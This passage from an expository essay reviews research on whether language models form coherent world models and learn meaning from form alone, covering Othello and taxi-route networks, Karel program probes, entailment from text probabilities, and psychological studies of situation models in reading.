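| Taxi, shortest routes with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the first taxi network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, the share fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% of the time with three quarters replaced.

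They also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They started with the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could. When the network made an impossible turn, they added the new street that allowed the largest number of the following turns. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

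The compression score depends heavily on the threshold for counting a move as accepted. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% gives the random-walk network a compression score of 0.79, with almost no loss on distinction. At 0.0001%, compression reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11, because the network then accepts nearly every move. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the taxi networks recovered the map at any threshold, but the random-walk network came much closer than its headline score of 0.50 suggests.

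### Why random data worked better

In both domains, the networks trained on random sequences recovered more structure than those trained on purposeful ones. One likely reason is that random sequences include more unusual states. Drivers taking the shortest route don't circle the block, so a network trained only on their routes gets little information about the streets they avoid.

The tournament collection was also far smaller than the set of random games. But the taxi network trained on routes with delays did far worse than the random-walk network even though it had 31 million sequences, about a third as many. This makes it harder to generalize from Othello to language, because people write for a purpose rather than at random.

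The tests may also be unfair to networks trained on purposeful behaviour, since they treat predictions of what is *likely* as judgements of what is *legal*. A network with a perfect street map that predicts drivers will take the shortest route should give almost no probability to a turn in the wrong direction, and this would lower its score on the distinction test. In games between people, the likely moves can also depend on more than the current position. Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' strength from their moves, so it could reasonably predict different continuations after two games that reached the same position. Neither point explains the failures after detours, though. When 10% of its moves were replaced by random legal ones, the tournament network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

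### Three people and three seats

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about who sits where. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow, which is the kind of information state that Belinda Li and colleagues looked for in BART and T5. If two lists of statements allow the same arrangements, a model should accept the same further statements after either list.

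GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that for about four fifths of the states tested, it accepted a further statement after one list and rejected it after an equivalent list. The highest compression score in the paper's table was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although its text states that no model exceeded 40%. The test used only five further statements per state, so the true rate of inconsistency is probably higher. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

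These puzzles are closer to ordinary language than the other tests, and the result is a serious problem for the claim that such models keep information states. Someone who knows what a set of statements means should draw the same conclusions from it regardless of phrasing.

### A bag of heuristics

One explanation for incoherence is that networks learn many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. In 2024, a group of student researchers looked for such rules in an Othello network trained on random games, and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes two of their examples:

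- If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs.
- If B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves, mark B4 as empty.

The first rule is often right, because a disc placed at the edge can capture a line of discs running towards the centre. But suppose the other player has discs on B4, C4, D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. A move to A4 might be legal because it traps a disc in another direction, but it would flip nothing in the row. The rule would then be wrong about all three squares.

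The network adds up the effects of many rules, each of which pushes its reading of a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty", so several correct rules can outweigh a mistaken one. When the A4 rule misfired, the students found that the network took longer to reach the right reading but usually got there in later layers. They also found hundreds of neurons that respond to particular lines of discs that make a move legal, and others that mainly respond to how many moves the players have made. The move count helps because a corner, for instance, is almost never legal early in the game. The students couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact procedure.

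Even if the network uses many local rules, it may still have a real model of the board, because local rules can jointly compute a state. Each component in a pocket calculator handles only a few binary digits, but together they add any two numbers that fit on the display. Othello-GPT also has too few layers to work through a game move by move, so it has to make many checks in parallel. An efficient parallel procedure may well look like many unrelated rules.

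The compression and distinction tests provide better evidence. A network of the same kind as the one in which the students found the heuristics passed both almost perfectly. Its parts may be disorganized, but it makes the same predictions for different routes to the same board and distinguishes between different boards, even after detours.

Mitchell was unimpressed by the original nonlinear probes, but she changed her mind about Othello when Nanda and colleagues' linear probes worked and her own attempts to disprove their claims failed. But she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use. If the students are right, she writes, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets by piling circles upon circles, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The network's rules couldn't easily be adapted to a 10 × 10 board, for example. She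 concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still missing.

The 10 × 10 board is a demanding test because the network has no tokens for the extra squares. A person who knows Othello could still play on it immediately, because "trap a line of discs" applies anywhere on any board, but a rule about A4 doesn't help with other squares. The heuristics therefore seem to limit the network's generality more than its coherence on the board it was trained on.

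In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table of memorized answers is at the bottom. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun, an orrery can show where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell suggests that models which track who is doing what in a story may be similar to orreries. On this scale, a system can have a good model for some questions and none for others.

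### What the networks bring to new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks can apply their knowledge of a world to new tasks. How a learner generalizes from examples depends on its assumptions, or *inductive bias*. If a network has learned that Othello is about boards, it should learn a new task about boards from few examples.

In each of 100 trials, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences. They then checked whether it gave the same label to new sequences that led to the same board, and whether it at least sometimes gave different labels to sequences that led to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second, while one that started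 from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello had not made the transformer better at generalizing by board.

The networks seemed to generalize partly according to which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to write out the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. This is consistent with the near-perfect distinction score in the earlier study, because a network can distinguish two boards when it predicts a game but not rely on the difference when it learns another task.

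The most striking result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions over time. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search found the correct law from the predictions of a simple model that had the true masses and positions.

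### Retests and repairs

Two papers from 2026 suggest that these failures have more specific causes. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the planetary failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the network represented two neighbouring positions as no more alike than two distant ones. Even after training, its map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which made a law about distance very hard to learn.

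Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary numbers for positions and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The new networks predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With two, the reverse was true. The network with 100 positions had a model closer to Kepler's, which describes orbits as ellipses, and it predicted better over long stretches. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws because it has learned a different coherent model. This evidence comes from probes, however, which don't show that the networks used what they encoded.

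In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the taxi network trained on random walks. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this made the network take the turn from that intersection to the destination in at least one ride. In another test, they activated the representation of one intersection and gave the network a turn. For 76.6% of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection then grew the most.

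They attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current position weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The representation of another intersection can then become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. In one class of these failures, removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 80%. Many of these confusions don't cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations.

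This changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. The network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, and the errors behind the failures came later, during the continuation. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the same routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still located the taxi correctly at the start. Vafa and colleagues' own data fit this account, since the network scored 100% on compression when they tested only one move ahead.

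These findings rebut much of the case against the random-walk network, but that network was already the best of the three. The networks trained on shortest routes may in fact lack a good map.

Changing the training objective may help models form a coherent state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network on shortest routes to predict several turns at once improved compression and helped it handle occasional detours. The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests why, since states that allow the same next turn often allow different turns a few steps later.

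In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) propose training a transformer to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next token. An ordinary transformer can look back at the whole text, so its training does little to make it summarize the situation as it goes. Teoh and colleagues prove that if their method succeeds perfectly, each internal state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future.

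### Poor semantics or none

Incoherence could mean that a model's states represent the world badly, or that they don't represent it at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a deflationary view on which language models resemble "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. On this view, even a large collection of heuristics lacks the sensitivity to structure that understanding requires.

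But mistakes alone can't show that a state represents nothing. We can call the taxi network's map wrong about a street only if we take it to be a map of Manhattan. People's mental maps are distorted too. Someone who sketches their home town from memory may straighten the river and leave out whole districts, but the sketch is still of that town. Mitchell thinks people probably also combine abstract models with heuristics, and guesses that limited memory pushes them towards abstraction. However, people can recover from errors by checking their surroundings, as a driver does by reading street signs after a wrong turn, while the taxi network has only its record of earlier turns.

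If a network's errors are widespread enough, it has no representation of the board, rather than an inaccurate one. There would be no reason to say that a network represented the board if its predictions after two games depended only on the wording of the transcripts and never on the board they led to. The tournament Othello network comes closest to this, with a compression score of zero, but it still distinguished boards better than an untrained network did, so it seems more accurate to say that it represents the board poorly than that it doesn't represent it at all.

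GPT-4's results on the seating puzzles are similar. On the dynamic account of meaning, a model that accepts a statement after one description and rejects it after an equivalent one has misunderstood at least one of the descriptions. But GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle, which it would not have done if it had no grasp of the sentences at all.

Incoherence gives little support to Bender and Koller's specific claim that training on form can't produce meaning even in principle. The Othello network trained on random games learned only from lists of moves, and it passed both tests almost perfectly. The proposed repairs for the taxi networks keep the same data and change only what the network has to predict. If form itself caused the incoherence, neither the Othello result nor these repairs should be possible.

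## Whether the training data was form alone: the test of computer programs

Unlike a list of Othello moves, most text contains a lot of information about the situation behind it. When a model learns from such text, a defender of the form-only claim can reply that the model didn't learn from form alone. Computer programs are useful for testing this reply because what a program does is precisely defined, and researchers can control how much of it the training text reveals.

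### Learning Java from code alone

Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what a program outputs for a given input. They argue that the system couldn't run a program if asked, because nothing in the code shows how to execute it.

Real code does contain some examples of what it does, though. Programmers write *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A line such as "assert add(2, 3) == 5" causes an error unless add(2, 3) gives 5. Bender and Koller hold that a system can't learn what code does from code without such examples. They accept that it could learn meaning from programs paired with unit tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret the tests.

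### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) tested whether a network needs that help. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on programs in Karel, a teaching language that controls a robot on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. The programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They had no loops or conditions, so each command led to exactly one new state.

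Each training example is a *specification* followed by a program. The specification contains five input grids and the output grid that the program produces from each. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and trained the network only to predict the next token. The data included the grids before the first command and after the last, but none in between.

For 92.4% of new specifications, the trained network wrote a program that turned all five inputs into the right outputs. As the network wrote, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's state after each command: which way the robot faced, where it was relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Their score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

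For the first half of training, the network wrote repetitive programs, about 10% of them correct. At one point it answered every specification with the same nine commands to pick up a marker. The probes sometimes scored well in this phase, but only because the effects of a single program are easy to learn. Over the next quarter the programs became more varied, though still no more than 25% were correct, and the probe scores fell to their lowest. In the last quarter the share of correct programs rose to over 90% and the probe scores rose too, reaching 63.2 for a linear probe and 82.3 for a neural network with two hidden layers. Probe scores and the share of correct programs were strongly correlated (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe), but many things improve together during training, so the correlation doesn't show that the network wrote correct programs because it tracked the robot.

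The network can't simply have been recalling grids. Every training program had at least six commands, so the data never showed the result of running only one to five. The strongest probe still got the robot's direction right about 87% to 89% of the time at these steps. Its accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 74.9% after five, as you would expect if small errors accumulated. But the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, the shortest length in the training data, which suggests some recall too.

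### Changing what the commands mean

The activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of commands, from which the probe works out the rest. Random labels, the usual control, wouldn't help here, because they would destroy the structure of the program that such a probe would be following. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands instead:

1. Keep the programs that the network wrote and the activations it computed while writing them.
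2. Give the commands new meanings. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" trade places. In another, all five commands change, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward, for instance, and "move" turns it left.
3. Run every program again from the same starting grid under the new meanings, which produces a new series of robot states.
4. Train a new probe to read the new states from the old activations, and compare its score with the original probe's.

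Under the original meanings, the program "turn right, move" makes the robot turn right and then step forward. With all five meanings changed, the same program makes it step forward and then turn left. If the activations encode only the list of commands, a probe that interprets the list should learn either set of meanings about equally well. But if they encode what the robot actually did, a probe for the new meanings has to convert one state into the other, and should do worse.

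| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes did best with the original meanings. The comparison separates the part of a probe's score that depends on the meanings behind the training data from the part that comes from the probe's own ability to follow a list of commands. The first part is small for the strongest probe, which scored 82.3 on the original meanings and 76.1 on meanings the network had never encountered, so most of its score is weak evidence about the network.

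Even the gaps may have other causes. Changing all five meanings makes four of the commands turn the robot instead of two, so its direction is harder to follow whatever the network has learned. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the network had also seen the output grids, which come from the original meanings. The original probe would therefore do better even if the network had only recorded commands and outputs.

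Jin and Rinard also ran the network with blank output grids. For the state one step earlier, the linear probe's advantage over the swapped version fell from 4.5 points to 0.7, while its advantage over the version with all five changed stayed at about 9. They consider the swap a very demanding comparison, because reflecting the robot's path often gives the swapped path. Even so, the outputs probably account for some of the original 4.5-point advantage.

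The evidence from probes is therefore weaker than it was for Othello, and Jin and Rinard didn't edit the activations to see whether the programs changed. But the network's success at its task is also evidence, because it would be very hard to write a program that produces the right output from five unfamiliar grids without any information about what the commands do.

### Whether the examples count as form

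The network received the grids as ordinary tokens, so they are form by Bender and Koller's broad definition. But a pair of grids is also a sample of what a program means, and the Java example excluded such samples. The grids seem to be both form and samples of meaning, because they are part of the text the network reads and also what the program in that text is about.

Jin and Rinard's result is therefore compatible with the claim that a system can't learn what code does from code alone, since their network never had to do so. As they point out, it does count against the claim that examples help only a system equipped to interpret them, because the network was trained only to predict the next token. Its examples also showed only the combined effect of six to ten commands, so it had to infer what individual commands do, somewhat as a reader works out an unfamiliar word from whole sentences.

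The two domains that Li and colleagues used for BART and T5 differ in the same way. In TextWorld, the game's responses can include the result of an action. Alchemy's text includes no results after the opening description, so it is closer to code without tests. Including results evidently helps, since BART chose instructions that could be carried out much more often once Toshniwal and colleagues added descriptions of the current state to its Alchemy training text.

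Ordinary prose falls in between. "Ann poured all the milk into a bowl, and now the jug was empty" works rather like a unit test for "pour". Writers leave out most such results because readers can infer them, and nothing marks the second half of this sentence as the result of the first. But a model trained on billions of sentences will encounter many that do state results.

### What a learner can get from assertions

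Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from unit tests under ideal conditions. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text around it. The learner can put questions to an oracle, which answers

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner must build a representation of each expression after asking a finite number of questions. A second program must then determine from any two representations, without asking further questions, whether the expressions are equal in a given context. If this always works, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning. The oracle is more helpful to the learner than any real corpus, because the learner chooses the questions and every answer is true.

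Emulation is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property that Merrill and colleagues call *strong transparency*. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 always equals 8. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one that the oracle marks as equal to 2+6, which is "8". It also stops at "8" for 5+3, and so gives both expressions the same representation.

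Variables can make emulation impossible. Suppose each program checks whether n < M, where n is written in the program and M is a secret value, either a whole number or infinity. The learner has to work out when this check gives the same result as the word "True". If it asks about various values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes, M might be infinite or it might be 1,001. The learner will build the same representations in both cases, but if M is 1,001, they will be wrong from n = 1,001 onwards. For any finite set of questions, some value of M leads to the same failure.

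Merrill and colleagues conclude that text-only systems appear to have fundamental limits. Their proofs don't cover natural language, but they expect its extra complexity to make learning harder.

This supports Bender and Koller less than it seems to, because the limit isn't specific to learning from text. Someone who ran the programs would also see a finite number of results and be no better able to rule out 1,001. The standard is also very strict, since it allows no errors in contexts of any length. If n never exceeds a million, a learner can find the boundary in about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

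In practice, networks can learn much from assertions. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on equations between logical formulas, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), where T means true and F false. No equation gave a formula's value outright. A probe then judged whether two new formulas were equal with 98.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% for an untrained network. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the researchers changed the language so that surrounding symbols could reverse the values of T and F. A network modelled on RoBERTa, which learns by filling in gaps, reached only 63.8% on the original language, even with a more flexible probe.

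The GPT-2 network succeeded only if its training data included equations between a formula and itself, such as (T∧F)=(T∧F). Without these, accuracy stayed at chance. The network needed evidence of what "=" means before it could use the other equations, much as Bender and Koller say a system must be able to interpret unit tests. Although the researchers had to make sure the data included this evidence, it was still only text.

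### Entailment from the choice of the next sentence

People reveal something about meaning even when they don't state outcomes, because what they say next depends on what they have already said. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use this to argue directly against Bender and Koller in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. A sentence x *entails* y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. The paper proves that the probabilities of texts can reveal which sentences entail which, provided that the model has learned those probabilities perfectly and the writers choose their sentences in a certain way.

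In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

In other words, after saying x, a speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x.

Suppose half of the speakers believe that John has one cat, and half that he has two. They can say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats", or stop. The first group has two honest options and chooses each with probability 1/2. The second has three and chooses each with probability 1/3. Only the second group ever says "two cats", so

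p("two cats", then "a cat") = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18

p("two cats", then "two cats") = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18

These are equal, so "two cats" entails "a cat". In the other direction, the probability of "a cat" followed by "two cats" is again 1/18, but both groups can say "a cat" twice, so the probability of "a cat" followed by "a cat" is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 13/72. Because these differ, "a cat" doesn't entail "two cats". Somebody could work this out from the frequencies without meeting John or his cats.

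Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. In the more general version, speakers weigh how much new information a sentence gives the listener against the effort of saying it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen call such speakers *Gricean*, after the philosopher Paul Grice. If $ marks the end of a text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

If x entails y, saying y after x adds nothing, just as repeating y adds nothing. Saying y after x is therefore as unlikely, relative to stopping, as repeating y.

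For four-word sentences, estimating these probabilities by counting would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times more. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy), the probability of y twice in a row, accurate, because people rarely repeat themselves that way. In a simulation with three possible situations and seven sentences, a very simple language model still separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance.

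In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tested the formula on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They took the logarithm of each side and subtracted the right from the left. The difference should be about zero for entailed pairs and higher for others. Across several collections of natural sentences, it distinguished the two well above chance, but in the opposite direction, with entailed pairs scoring higher. On these collections, models that were better at predicting text also tended to do better on the reversed test. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" mostly followed the predicted direction.

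The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. "I have two cats. I have a cat" sounds odd, but writers often explain or restate a point. The researchers found that at least 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles were already entailed by the five sentences before them. By their rough calculation, the figure for Gricean speakers would be well under 0.01%.

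Real models' predictions therefore reflect entailment, as the argument from 2022 suggested, but not in the way its assumptions implied. Researchers needed sentence pairs that people had already labelled to discover that the formula worked backwards. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so it doesn't settle what words refer to. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog", and there were as many dogs as there are now cats, the probabilities could stay the same.

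### A dilemma for the form-only claim

If unit tests, game responses and sentences that state outcomes count as more than form, Jin and Rinard's result does not refute the claim that form alone cannot yield meaning. But then hardly any real corpus is form alone, and the claim may not apply to the language models people actually train. If these things count as form, the claim applies to real corpora, but a network has learned from form at least part of what the commands in a language mean.

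Bender and Koller could reply that real text states outcomes too rarely to matter. That might be true, but it concerns how much data a learner needs, not what is possible in principle. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) also stress in *Philosophy of understanding* that training limits the information a model gets about the world, but they know of no definitive reason why such models couldn't come to understand language.

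A better reply is that a stated outcome only connects text to more text, so the word "key" still doesn't refer to any key. This reply works for English but not for many Java programs, whose output is text. A system that could predict the output of any such program would have learned what Bender and Koller say it can't, whether or not its words referred to anything. To use this reply, Bender and Koller would have to base their argument on reference and drop the Java example.

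They could also try to save the example by counting everything except explicit statements of outcomes as form. But the cats show that what people choose to say next also carries information about meaning. Othello transcripts contain no statements, yet the state of the board can be inferred from them. Removing all such information would require a corpus whose writers chose their words without regard to what they meant.

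Without the grids, Jin and Rinard's programs would be such a corpus. If every command was equally likely at every step, a list of commands contains no information about what any of them does, and Bender and Koller are right that no learner could work it out from the list. Programmers don't choose commands at random, though. They would rarely write "turn left" straight after "turn right", because one undoes the other, and they would have no reason to turn left four times in a row. A network trained on human-written Karel programs might learn from the rarity of these sequences that the two turns cancel out and that four of either make a full circle. It still couldn't learn which command means left, because programmers who swapped the meanings of the two commands would avoid the same sequences.

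## What human readers build: situation models

Writers can leave most outcomes unstated because readers work them out. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "John spread jam on some bread. The knife had been dipped in poison." The passage doesn't state that John used the knife to spread the jam or that the bread is dangerous, but readers infer both and realize that John may die if he eats it.

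Many psychologists think that readers understand a text by building a *situation model*, a mental representation of the situation the text describes rather than of its wording. People usually have this standard in mind when they ask whether a machine understands what it reads. But human readers don't always meet it, so a fair comparison depends on what they do build.

Until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant forming a mental representation of the text itself, according to Zwaan and Radvansky's *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998). Two books changed this in 1983. In one, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch introduced the term "situation model", and in the other, Philip Johnson-Laird used "mental model" for much the same thing. Neither book denied that readers also represent the text.

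### Wording, propositions and situation

Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels. The *surface structure* is the exact words and grammar. The *textbase* is the set of propositions the text expresses, such as chase(dog, cat) for "a dog chases a cat". The *situation model* combines those propositions with the reader's knowledge into a single picture of what is going on.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, illustrate slightly modified versions of the levels with a story about a princess. She climbs out of a tower window while her mother is asleep, wanders off and ends up in a forest. A reader can answer "Who climbed out?" from the subject of one sentence. "Where did she go after escaping?" requires connecting several sentences and recognizing that climbing out of the window was an escape. "What would have happened if her mother had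 been awake?" requires imagining a situation the story doesn't describe, in which the mother sees her.

Johnson-Laird's mental models are easiest to explain with a row of objects:

- The cup is to the left of the plate. The plate is to the left of the jug.
- The cup is to the left of the plate. The cup is to the left of the jug.

The first description fits only one order: cup, plate, jug. Someone who pictures this order can see that the cup is to the left of the jug, which the description doesn't mention. Someone who stored only the two propositions would need a further rule to work this out, namely that if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C.

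The second description fits two layouts, because the plate and the jug could be in either order. In dynamic semantics, the information state would contain both. A reader who builds one layout at a time has to choose between them, build both or leave part of the layout open. Bower and Morrow (1990) say in *Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* that people find it easier to build a layout when each new object has a definite place in it. Otherwise they have to hold several fragments in short-term memory until they learn how the fragments fit together.

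Johnson-Laird also used models to define coherence. A description is coherent only if a suitably educated reader can build at least one consistent model of it. If somebody adds "The jug is to the left of the cup" to the first description, no row of objects fits the whole description, although each sentence makes sense by itself.

Connections between neighbouring sentences aren't enough for coherence either. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a passage in which two Danish fishmongers fight. The next sentences mention a cousin in prison, the cousin's age, a stay in Italy, a wife who lost her bathing cap, and her double-parked car. Each sentence mentions something from the one before, but together they don't describe any situation a reader could picture.

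A situation model also differs from a *schema*, which is what psychologists call general knowledge about a type of situation, such as what usually happens in a restaurant. The situation model represents one particular lunch with one companion. Readers use schemas to build it, so they can assume there was a waiter even if the story doesn't mention one.

### Three turtles and a fish

People forget wording quickly. Langston's *Psychology of Language, Notes 8* describes a 1967 experiment in which Jacqueline Sachs tested people's memory for sentences in a story about telescopes. Immediately after a sentence, people noticed changes to its wording as readily as changes to its meaning. After another 80 syllables, they noticed only changes to its meaning. This shows they had kept something other than the words, but it could have been just a list of propositions.

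In *Sentence memory*, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972) found a way to separate propositions from situations. Some participants heard "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Others heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log. Participants later judged whether they had heard particular sentences before, including some with "it" in place of "them".

People who had heard that the turtles were on the log often thought they had heard the version with "it", but people who had heard that the turtles were beside the log rarely made this mistake. If the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log, so both versions describe the same scene. If the turtles are beside the log, the two versions put the fish in different places.

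The two cases differ only in whether the change affected the scene. Memory for wording can't explain the difference in results, because the same pronoun changed in both cases. Neither can memory for propositions, because beneath(fish, turtles) became beneath(fish, log) each time.

Radvansky, Gerard and colleagues (1990), in *Younger and Older Adults' Use of Mental Models*, applied the same idea to events. They played sentences to 16 younger and 16 older adults, gave them up to ten minutes of addition problems, and then had them pick out each sentence they had heard from a set of four. One set included these two pairs:

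- The girl was given a complete pedicure *at the podiatrist's* / *by the podiatrist*.
- The girl had her handbag stolen *at the podiatrist's* / *by the podiatrist*.

The sentences in the first pair probably describe the same event, while those in the second describe very different events, since podiatrists don't normally rob their clients. Participants chose the other member of the pair 38.8% of the time when the sentence came from a pair like the first, compared with 21.4% for pairs like the second.

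The effect is clearer if we exclude cases where participants chose an entirely wrong pair. When they chose the right pair, they picked the right sentence about 77% of the time if the two sentences described different events, but only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance, if both described the same event. Both age groups showed the same pattern.

Both studies are open to criticism. Radvansky and colleagues had participants rate how easy each sentence was to imagine as they listened, and acknowledge that this may have encouraged them to form mental models. Rachev repeated the experiment by Bransford and colleagues in Bulgarian in 2025 and found no significant evidence that the confusions depended on whether two sentences described the same situation. A catalogue of replications lists the outcome as uninformative, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but the turtle experiment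 alone is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

### A sweatshirt and a building

Memory tests given after reading can't show what readers represent while they read. *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension* (Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, 1987) examined these representations using stories about a person and an object. In one story, John either puts on or takes off his sweatshirt before jogging. The story then follows John, calling him "he", and doesn't mention the sweatshirt again.

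Two sentences later, the word "sweatshirt" appeared and participants indicated whether they recognized it from the story. They took longer if John had taken the sweatshirt off. In a third experiment, the story itself referred back to the sweatshirt, and participants read that sentence more slowly if he had left it behind. The two versions differed in whether John still had the sweatshirt, but both mentioned it once, at the same distance from the test, so a record of the text should have been equally easy to search.

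Gordon Bower and Daniel Morrow describe a 1987 experiment, which they ran with Steven Greenspan, that measured closeness more precisely. Forty Stanford students memorized the plans of two buildings, each with four rooms and four objects per room, until they could reproduce them perfectly. They then read eight stories, each 19 lines long, about somebody moving around one of the buildings, for example to look for a burglar. After a sentence such as "Wilbur walked from the library into the reception room", the story stopped and the names of two objects appeared. The students had to decide as quickly as possible whether the objects were in the same room.

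The students were fastest for objects in the room that Wilbur had just entered, followed by objects in the room he had left, then those in another room in the same building, and finally those in a room in the other building. The advantage for Wilbur's new room was just as large when the sentence ended with the room he had left, so it did not arise simply because the new room was mentioned last.

A later experiment gives stronger evidence against an explanation based on wording. In its building, people could reach some rooms only through another room. Readers learned that a character walked from room A to room C, with no mention of room B in between. They still answered questions about B faster than questions about A, which the sentence had just named. They must have combined the sentence with their memory of the building's plan and followed the character's route.

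Readers also follow a character's thoughts. When a character was in one room but thinking about painting another, readers took 2.18 seconds to answer questions about objects in the room she was thinking about and 2.36 seconds for objects in the room she was in. They took about as long (2.35 seconds) for objects in a room that played no part in the scene. Readers also located objects near the main character faster (2.46 seconds) than objects near a minor one (2.62 seconds). Closeness in a situation model therefore depends on what matters to the story as well as on distance.

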